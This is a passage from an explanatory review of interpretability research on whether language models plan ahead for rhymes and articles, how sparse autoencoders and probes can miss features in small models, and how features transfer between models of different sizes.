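- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

A probe that predicts the future word meets neither condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its later output is easy to predict, but producing it doesn't require planning.

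Forward planning can also occur without backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", removing a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might stop the model from naming the city. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect the words leading up to "Austin".

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small test of backward planning, since only one word has to fit the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a". A model that always writes "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall for each article, which is how often the model chose that article when it was correct.

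Every Qwen-3 model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". Recall for "an" rose from zero in the two smallest models to above 0.8 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Amplifying the features for the upcoming noun fivefold made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models much more likely to write "an" where they had wrongly written "a". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly written it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models apparently write "a" by default and need the noun features only to write "an", so a correct "a" is poor evidence of planning.

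A simpler explanation would be that the noun feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, because the directions for the two words happen to lie close together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the others fixed. Deleting the noun features then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of their effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

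A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the researchers found similar results. Recall of "is" was just below chance at 4 billion parameters and perfect at 8 billion. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, while the 14-billion-parameter model often changed the number to match the verb.

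The size at which planning appears depends on the task and on training. Among Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, those without instruction tuning chose "an" more often than the tuned versions did, so size alone does not explain why the tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model failed completely. But none of the untuned models reliably chose "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task is closer to ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

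Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and the models had few features for the coming noun. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "two loaves of bread". When the researchers swapped noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and the rate generally rose with size.

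### Little planning across a whole line

A model can plan much further ahead when it writes a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time.

The larger models usually wrote most of the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This carried over the rhyming sound, such as "-ayed", which influenced the choice of the last word.

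To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The researchers checked this by removing the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then having the model complete each with the new rhyme features still amplified. The model was about equally likely to finish either line with the new rhyme.

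A few couplets did show planning over shorter distances. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model had finished writing "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features while the models continued children's stories, the larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to the chosen word, for example by writing "a recurring dream". Even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the continuations made sense, contained the chosen word and adapted the context to fit it.

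### Rhyme information that most models do not use

The Qwen3 results could be specific to that family. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for planning at the line break in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, they did much better. To measure how far this information was specific to the line break, Ma and Rui compared it with the first token of the second line:

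$$\text{gap}=\max_{\ell}\left(\text{accuracy at the line break}_{\ell}-\text{accuracy at the next token}_{\ell}\right),$$

where ℓ is the layer.

In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest. Even when the gap is zero, the line break may hold information about the rhyme, because the next token may hold just as much.

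A model could also copy the rhyme to the line break without using that copy. Ma and Rui tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and that included the opening words of the second line. They patched the model's state at the line break, taking it from one run and inserting it into the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme.

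In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the best single layer redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers also replaced the states in all layers at once, either at the rhyming word in the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the rhyme changed in some of the models.

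| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

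So most of the models rely on the rhyming word itself, which they can attend to while writing the second line. Gemma-3-27B does the same in its early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the influence of the rhyming word drops sharply and the influence of the line break rises.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and there could still be a small effect at the line break in Qwen3. But the contrast between the models is probably real, because Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the test with steering on far more prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme 85 to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40.

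Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B could still store the rhyme at the line break as a backup. To find out, researchers would have to block attention to the rhyming word and then patch the line break again.

### Five heads that move the rhyme

Ma and Rui traced the change in Gemma-3-27B to a few attention heads. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyming word, then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads at the line break with those from the other prompt.

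Replacing up to three of these heads had almost no effect. Replacing five, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. The heads may carry overlapping information, which would let the unchanged ones preserve the original rhyme.

This test does not show that the information came from the rhyming word, since the heads could have picked it up elsewhere. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version in two stages:

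1. Run the original prompt with only the state at the rhyming word replaced, and record the five heads' outputs at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, but insert the recorded outputs.

Information about the new rhyme can now travel only from the rhyming word through the five heads to the line break. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did feed-forward layers in a similar test.

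This is good evidence for how the rhyme reaches the line break. It doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B meets the condition for backward planning, because Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, not whether the earlier words led up to it.

### Planning reported at 1 billion parameters

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, seem to contradict these results. They report planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They call it implicit planning, but their definition is similar to Hanna and Ameisen's. A representation must influence a later word, and the words in between must make that word more likely.

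For each of ten rhyming sounds, the researchers collected 85 first lines and averaged the models' activations near the end of the line. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two rhymes' averages. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. For the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", for example, they checked whether the model would again end it with a word that rhymes with "trick". All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. They restored the new rhyme at similar rates in lines written under steering, so the topic of the first line probably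 can't explain the result.

Maar and colleagues also asked models questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale". In all 23 models, steering the model towards the other noun before it began its answer also shifted its choice between "a" and "an".

### How far the disagreement is one of definition

Much of the conflict disappears once the tests are separated:

| What researchers tested | Where they found it |
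|---|---|
| Changing the state at the first line's last word changes the rhyme | All 23 models in Maar and colleagues' study, and most of those tested by Ma and Rui |
| The second line favours its rhyme even without the first line | All 23 models in Maar and colleagues' study |
| A line written under steering suits the new rhyme better than the original line does | No clear evidence in Qwen-3 up to 14 billion parameters |
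| Changing the state at the line break has a large effect on the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B |

An effect from steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because steering there would also affect a model that improvised its second line and then looked back for a rhyme. Ma and Rui found this effect in most of their models but did not count it as evidence of a plan at the line break.

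The deletion test is better evidence, but it removes only the last word, so a model could pass it by preparing for the rhyme just a few words in advance, as Qwen-3 sometimes did with "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen's test is stricter because the model is already being pushed towards the new rhyme, and the line must add to that effect. The test could therefore miss a modest amount of backward planning.

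Whether a small model appears to plan ahead also depends on how researchers score its choice of article. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 80% to "a" and 20% to "an" when the answer is "elephant". It always ranks "a" first, so its recall of "an" is zero. If steering towards "whale" lowers the probability of "an" to 5%, the coming noun still influences the article. Maar and colleagues' measure, which is based on many sampled answers, would detect that influence.

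Some of the differences come from how the experiments were designed. Maar and colleagues' prompts contained two examples, one with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen's prompts contained one randomly chosen example, which would have used "a" about three quarters of the time and may have encouraged small models to repeat "a".

The steering in Maar and colleagues' article test might also change the article directly rather than through the noun. They addressed a similar possibility only in Gemma3 27B, using questions about how many objects were left. For one question whose answer was 3, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Without steering, the model never wrote "1" after being given "is", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. But across all the test questions of this kind, steering switched the verb to "is" in only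 9% of cases, so the switch may have depended largely on that one question.

The studies agree more closely about planning for a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. Steering changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, even if planning for a rhyming sound does not.

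### Why size was not enough

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn planning late because they must both represent the future word and learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context. Simpler ways of reducing the loss may therefore come first. This explanation is close to the capacity view, though the weak noun features in the mid-sized models are also consistent with planning ability growing gradually.

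They also point to a feature of ordinary training that reduces the need to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" for the next prediction, so the model can predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

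Differences between model families show that size alone does not determine whether a model uses a plan at the line break. Gemma2 9B uses one, while Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same shape, with 62 and 64 layers and widths of 5,376 and 5,120. Llama-3.1-70B is deeper and wider than either.

How the models divide text into tokens may partly explain the difference. Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine the comma and line break at the end of the first line into one token, while Gemma-3 keeps them separate. But the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokeniser and show no effect at the line break, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training. Greater size may have contributed to the effect within Gemma-3, but in the other two families even the largest models held information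 about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

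## How to tell an absent feature from an undetected one

Probes had already found rhyme information in several models that did not use a plan at the line break. Researchers who report that a small model lacks a feature usually have less evidence than this. They searched the model, often with a sparse autoencoder, and did not find it.

Suppose they were looking for a feature for Havering, one of London's boroughs. Their search could fail for several reasons:

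- The model does not represent Havering.
- The text sample rarely or never mentions it.
- The dictionary has too few entries to include something so rare.
- The researchers looked at the wrong layer or token.
- The model represents Havering through a combination of features or a non-linear code, which no single direction captures.
- The dictionary has split the concept among several entries or absorbed it into an entry for something else.

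### Too few examples

Suppose a concept occurs once per million tokens on average, and each occurrence is independent of the others. A sample of *T* tokens then misses it entirely with probability

$$(1-10^{-6})^{T}\approx e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If Havering is mentioned on average once per million tokens, and the mentions are independent, a sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. The chance is higher in real text, because mentions of a borough tend to occur together in the same document. If every document that mentions Havering does so five times, a million tokens contain only 0.2 such documents on average.

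| Sample | Chance of no mention if mentions are independent | If they come in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 37% | 82% |
| 3 million | 5% | 55% |
| 10 million | Less than 0.01% | 14% |

A single mention is also not enough to identify a feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had a language model describe each dictionary entry from 16 passages. Even if mentions are independent, a sample needs about 23 million tokens to have a 95% chance of containing 16.

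Researchers can miss a feature if none of their prompts mention the concept, so they can write prompts that do. The dictionary must also have learned an entry for the concept, which depends on the text used to train the dictionary.

### Dictionary size and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for particular concepts. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, took the five most active features at the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

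Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, of 34 million entries. The model clearly had information about the other 40%. It may have features for them that the dictionary missed, or it may represent them by combining broader features. In the paper's example, a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

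Anthropic tested whether its dictionaries of Sonnet's features covered 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones often did not. As a rough rule, a dictionary with *n* entries in use had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that occurs once in *n* tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million entries in use, so it had an even chance for concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens. The same chance for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion entries in use. Anthropic says that finding all of Sonnet's features this way would take far more computation than training the model did.

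Marcílio-Jr and Eler used a SmolLM2 dictionary with 36,864 entries. If the same rule applied and every entry were in use, its threshold would be about once in 37,000 tokens. Someone who compared this dictionary with the largest Sonnet dictionary would find many rare concepts only in Sonnet's, even if both models represented them equally well.

A dictionary may lack a feature for a rare concept because the dictionary saw too few examples of it in training, or because the model did. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which, because they trained their dictionaries on text similar to Sonnet's own training data.

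Researchers can also miss a feature by looking only at the most active ones. In one prompt, Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked 97th and 70th by activity.

### Split and absorbed features

A larger dictionary does not always make a concept easier to find. In Sonnet's smallest dictionary, with a million entries, one feature represented San Francisco. The dictionary with 4 million entries had two narrower features instead, and the largest had eleven. A search for a single San Francisco feature might therefore succeed only in the smallest dictionary.

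*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that is harder to see than splitting, which at least leaves recognisable parts. An entry for a general concept sometimes fails to activate because a more specific entry has taken over its role.

This happens because training rewards sparse codes. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions of length 1, *p* and *c*, at right angles to each other. At the word "short", the activation is *p* + *c*. An autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

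| Entries active at "short" | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for *p* and one for *c* | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One for (*p* + *c*)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The entry for "short" now carries the information about the first letter, and the entry for "starts with S" does not activate.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the autoencoder's entry for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

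The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One entry was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model could give the word's first letter. The entry for "short" had only about a fifth as much of the S direction in its vector but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting this entry strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the S component from its vector.

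Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary is therefore more likely to include a rare concept, but its entries for general concepts can be less complete. This is a particular problem for research on abstract features, because many specific concepts can absorb an abstract one. For example, an entry for "animal" could fail to activate on text about dogs, horses or whales if each has its own entry.

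Chanin and colleagues consider their figures an underestimate because they counted a case only when the general entry did not activate and a single other entry clearly dominated. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

To find a concept split across several dictionary entries, researchers can train a probe on the best entry, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues counted an added entry as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the share of active cases that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases that are active. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same procedure and counts an entry as representing a first letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. An entry that is active only on words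 starting with S but misses three quarters of them scores exactly 0.4, so a small change in the cutoff could decide whether the concept counts as present.

A search can also miss a feature by looking at the wrong layer or token. In the first-letter task, changing the activation at the word itself had little effect after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because attention had already moved the letter information to the last token. Models of different sizes may move information at different depths, so a fair comparison should search every layer and all the relevant tokens.

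### Different dictionaries from the same model

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model can produce two quite different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both paired it with the same feature in the second autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

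Two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain mostly different features. They shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, and 42% in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. So if 58% of the features in a Pythia-160M dictionary have no counterpart in another model's dictionary, that alone is no evidence that the models differ.

Training more dictionaries helps less than one might expect. If every feature had a 42% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all of eight further ones:

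$$(1-0.42)^8\approx0.013.$$

In Pythia-160M, the actual figure was about 35%. Features therefore differ greatly in how reliably autoencoders find them. Features that were often active tended to appear in every dictionary, and rarely active ones in only one. Some features found in only one dictionary still had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

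Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher with the older method, which penalises the size of the code, than with the newer one, which keeps the *k* largest entries. Researchers comparing two models therefore need to use the same method, dictionary size and amount of training for both. They should also train at least two dictionaries per model to see how much disagreement comes from the seed alone.

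In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 96 dictionaries with 16,384 entries each, all from one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time on average, but few features were close to that average. Most reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

Removing a set of unstable features damaged the model much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The comparison used fewer stable features because they are active more often. The descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise.

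The dictionaries seem to describe this shared region in different ways, just as two people can locate every point in a town using different, equally valid pairs of axes. A feature missing from a small model's dictionary could therefore be a combination of several entries that are there. To check this, researchers can take the feature's direction from another dictionary for the same model and measure how much of it those entries can jointly reconstruct.

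### Activation that no entry explains

Every sparse autoencoder leaves part of the activation unexplained, which is the reconstruction error *e* = *h* − *ĥ*.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They could predict about half of it with a fixed linear transformation of the original activation, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. Random error could not be predicted this way, so the result suggests that dictionaries consistently fail to learn certain parts of the activation space.

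Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but the errors were highest on mostly the same tokens as in smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear transformation could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active entries was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The features from the unpredictable part were less interpretable, so this part probably contains fewer ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned. Relative to its size, it still affected the loss about as much as the predictable part did.

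A concept without a dictionary entry could therefore be in the error *e*, and researchers can check by training a probe on *e*. If the probe detects the concept, the dictionary missed it.

Some of the error may come from features that vary along a circle or another continuous shape, which can use up many dictionary entries. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial points around a circle, the autoencoders learned dozens of entries for short arcs and none for the whole circle. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra entries much sooner, so the problem may be milder in real models.

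### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary that Bayazit and colleagues used to follow features through training, can also compare two different models. For each text, it calculates one set of strengths *f*, then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own vectors:

$$\hat h^{A}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{A}+b^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{B}+b^{B}.$$

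If entry *j* has a long vector for model A and one of almost zero length for model B, it appears to be exclusive to A. With a large model as A and a small one as B, this looks like a direct way to find features that exist only in the large one. But the standard training penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{A}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert\right),$$

can make shared features look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which this happens.

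The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength *a* in one of the models, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with a vector of length *d*, with *f* fixed at 1. The cost is (*a* − *d*)² + λ*d*, which is lowest at

$$d=\max\left(a-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

If the feature has strength 1 in the large model and 0.3 in the small one, a penalty of λ = 0.6 reduces the lengths to 0.7 and 0. The crosscoder then shows the feature as absent from the small model, even though it is present. The method is therefore least reliable when small models have weak versions of large models' features, which is what the gradual view predicts.

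Minder and colleagues call the second one "decoupling". If both models have a feature at the same strength, the crosscoder can use one shared entry with two vectors of length 1, which gives a penalty of λ*f*(1 + 1). It can also use two entries, one for each model, that are always active together, which gives a penalty of λ*f* + λ*f*. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared entry.

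Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by comparing Gemma 2 2B before and after it was tuned for chat. For each entry that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they calculated how well its activity explained the original model's activations:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\left\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{original}}(x)\right\rVert^2.$$

The test measures how strongly a feature is present in the base model and divides this by the same measure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to the error and to the reconstruction shows whether shrinkage or decoupling made a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them had one of these problems.

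The researchers greatly reduced both problems by removing the penalty and keeping only the largest activations in each batch of text. Vectors then have no direct pressure to shrink, and a duplicated feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

Both versions of Gemma have vectors of the same length, so researchers can test the chat model's direction directly in the original model. With models of different widths, they would have to find a new direction in the small model that follows the entry's activity, which is in effect training a probe.

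*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes another solution: reserving some dictionary entries for each model and sharing the rest. By design, the entries reserved for one model contribute nothing to the other's reconstruction. But finding a concept in one model's reserved entries doesn't prove that the other model lacks it, since the crosscoder could still place a shared concept in both reserved sections.

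### Probes and control tasks

A probe can find a concept that has no dictionary entry. Chanin and colleagues tested publicly available dictionaries in the first-letter experiments, and none did as well as a linear probe. But a probe can succeed by memorising its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a real task such as identifying parts of speech, they create a control task by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

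Suppose a probe for a large model scores 92% on the real task and 85% on the control, while a probe for a small model scores 80% and 60%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 7 points for the large model and 20 for the small one. Much of the large model's higher accuracy could come from memorisation.

Linear probes can fit labels more easily in wider models, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. A probe on 4,096 coordinates can usually fit any set of labels for 1,000 examples, while a probe on 256 coordinates almost never can if the labels are random. Researchers can reduce this difference by compressing both models' activations to the same number of coordinates, though this may discard the feature they are looking for.

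Gurnee and colleagues also limited the number of inputs by training sparse probes on only a few neurons. They tested over 100 features in ten categories across the seven Pythia models. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but some features hardly changed. Others gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models or split into narrower features.

A single-neuron probe that works only in the larger models is weak evidence that the feature is new. If a probe on all the neurons also works in the small model, the small model already has the feature, spread over more neurons. If only a non-linear probe works, and it still fails a control task with random labels, the small model may encode the feature in a more complicated way.

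The claim that the large model has the feature needs checking too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that autoencoders can produce plausible features even from a transformer with random weights. Researchers should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the large model.

### Models with known features

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows how many features a search has missed. Korznikov and colleagues could measure this more directly in their sparse five-layer model, whose neurons have fairly clear meanings. They treated the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream as a true feature and checked how closely other methods recovered it.

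A sparse autoencoder and a transcoder were each given the correct number of dictionary entries, 8,192, and the correct number of active ones. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and the most similar one in the dictionary was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. Paulo and Belrose required at least 0.7 to count two features as the same, so the autoencoder's average match would fall below their threshold. The transcoder probably did better because it also had access to the input of the feed-forward layer.

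These figures come from a small model trained on children's stories, so the error rates may differ elsewhere. They do show that an autoencoder can miss features even when its size and sparsity are exactly right. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in artificial data with known features, autoencoders could recover the region that a group of features occupied without recovering the individual features.

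Researchers could plant features in ordinary models to measure how often a search misses them. They would add invented words, each with a known meaning and frequency, to the training text of a small and a large model, then confirm that both models can use the words. If a search then found 90% of the planted concepts in the large model and 40% in the small one, much of any difference in the natural concepts it found could come from the search rather than the models.

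### An ordered test for absence

These problems suggest an order for testing a claim that a small model lacks a feature. For example, Hanna and Ameisen found very few features for "accountant" before the article "an" in the smallest Qwen-3 models.

1. **Behaviour.** Test whether the model can do anything that requires the concept, using several prompt formats and the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy. Success on new examples rules out complete absence. The small Qwen-3 models could sometimes name the profession after "an", so the open question is whether they represented it any earlier.
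2. **A matched probe.** Train the same kind of probe on both models, at every layer and relevant token, with the same examples and a control task. If it works in the large model and fails in the small one, the small model probably has no strong linear representation of the concept at those places. A weak or non-linear one remains possible.
3. **A larger dictionary.** Train dictionaries of several sizes on enough text, and search combinations of entries and the error as well as single entries. This can reveal a category that the researchers had not thought to probe, such as "job in finance". The same search should also find other concepts that are about as common, or its failure to find "accountant" means little.
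4. **Intervention.** Take an activation from a prompt where the small model clearly represents "accountant" and insert it before the article. If "an" becomes more likely, the later part of the mechanism exists and the model fails to activate it in time. If nothing changes at any layer or strength, the model probably lacks that later part too, or represents the profession differently at the two points.
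5. **Brief fine-tuning.** Train the small model on a few hundred examples, and train another copy on an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty. If it learns the real task much faster, it probably had some of the necessary structure already. If it fails even with long training, limited capacity becomes more likely.
6. **Several seeds.** Repeat the search with different dictionary seeds, then with separately trained copies of the model. Baherwani and colleagues found that some copies of a small model learned a task while others did not. If ten out of ten copies lack the feature, up to 26% of all such copies could still have it, at 95% confidence.

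The steps run roughly from least to most expensive, since training new copies of a model costs far more than testing its behaviour. Fine-tuning also comes after the steps that leave the weights unchanged, because it may create the feature that researchers are looking for.

Passing every step still doesn't prove absence. Suppose a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the small model has the feature or lacks it, and the search would find 60% of existing features, as it did with the London boroughs. After an empty search, the probability that the feature is present falls from 50% to

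$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1}\approx29\%.$$

If a feature has a 50% chance of existing before a search, and the search would find 95% of existing features, failing to find it lowers that chance to about 5%. Repeating the search with different dictionaries lowers it less than independent searches would, because dictionaries tend to miss the same features. Combining different methods is more informative, but all of them could still miss a feature that is very rare or encoded in an unfamiliar way.

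Even a better search cannot show that a feature is absent in every sense, because the small model receives the same text as the large one. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute "accountant" from the small model's activations even if the model itself never does. "Absent" can therefore only mean that the model does not represent the concept in a form that a specified kind of probe can read or that its own later layers can use.

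## What a feature catalogue built from small models can predict about large ones

Finding all of a large model's features could take more computation than training it, so researchers would save a great deal if a small model's catalogue also described the large one. Using it that way risks three errors:

- The large model has features that the catalogue lacks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that 5 of 23 concepts worked for steering in Pythia-160M and 9 in Pythia-6.9B. A list of the small model's steerable concepts would therefore miss at least four.
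- The entries do not match one to one. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in a small model with the most similarly active feature in a larger one. Sometimes several small-model features had the same partner, which could be a more general feature or just the least bad match.
- The entry survives but does something different. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved a feature from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. It kept its effect on one attention head and had the opposite effect on another.

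### Moving features by stitching

To stitch two models together, Chen and colleagues ran both on the same text and fitted a linear map in each direction between their residual streams:

$$h_{\text{large}}\approx h_{\text{small}}P_{\uparrow}+b_{\uparrow},\qquad h_{\text{small}}\approx h_{\text{large}}P_{\downarrow}+b_{\downarrow}.$$

A feature with direction *w* in the small model then has direction *wP*↑ in the large one, and the same maps can transfer a whole sparse autoencoder.

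They tested the maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in the other. They also mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space and back. The table gives the loss in each case.

| Models | Small model | Large model | Start in small, finish in large | Large model after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
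| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The stitched GPT-2 model predicts text about as well as the small model alone, but the stitched Gemma 2 model does much worse than either original. Its loss of 3.28 means a perplexity of 26.6, compared with 12.4 and 10.6 for the separate models. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals', which is fair for GPT-2 but not for Gemma 2.

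A dictionary transferred from the smaller Gemma model can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions, because the smaller model has only 2,304. It left 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained, twice the share that the original dictionary left unexplained in the smaller model. Transferred dictionaries are more useful as a starting point for training, and in Pythia they cut the computation needed to train a good dictionary for the larger model by 30 to 50%.

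To find out which kinds of feature transfer, the researchers had another model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but giving them unrelated meanings. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. They then correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next token before and after transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly.

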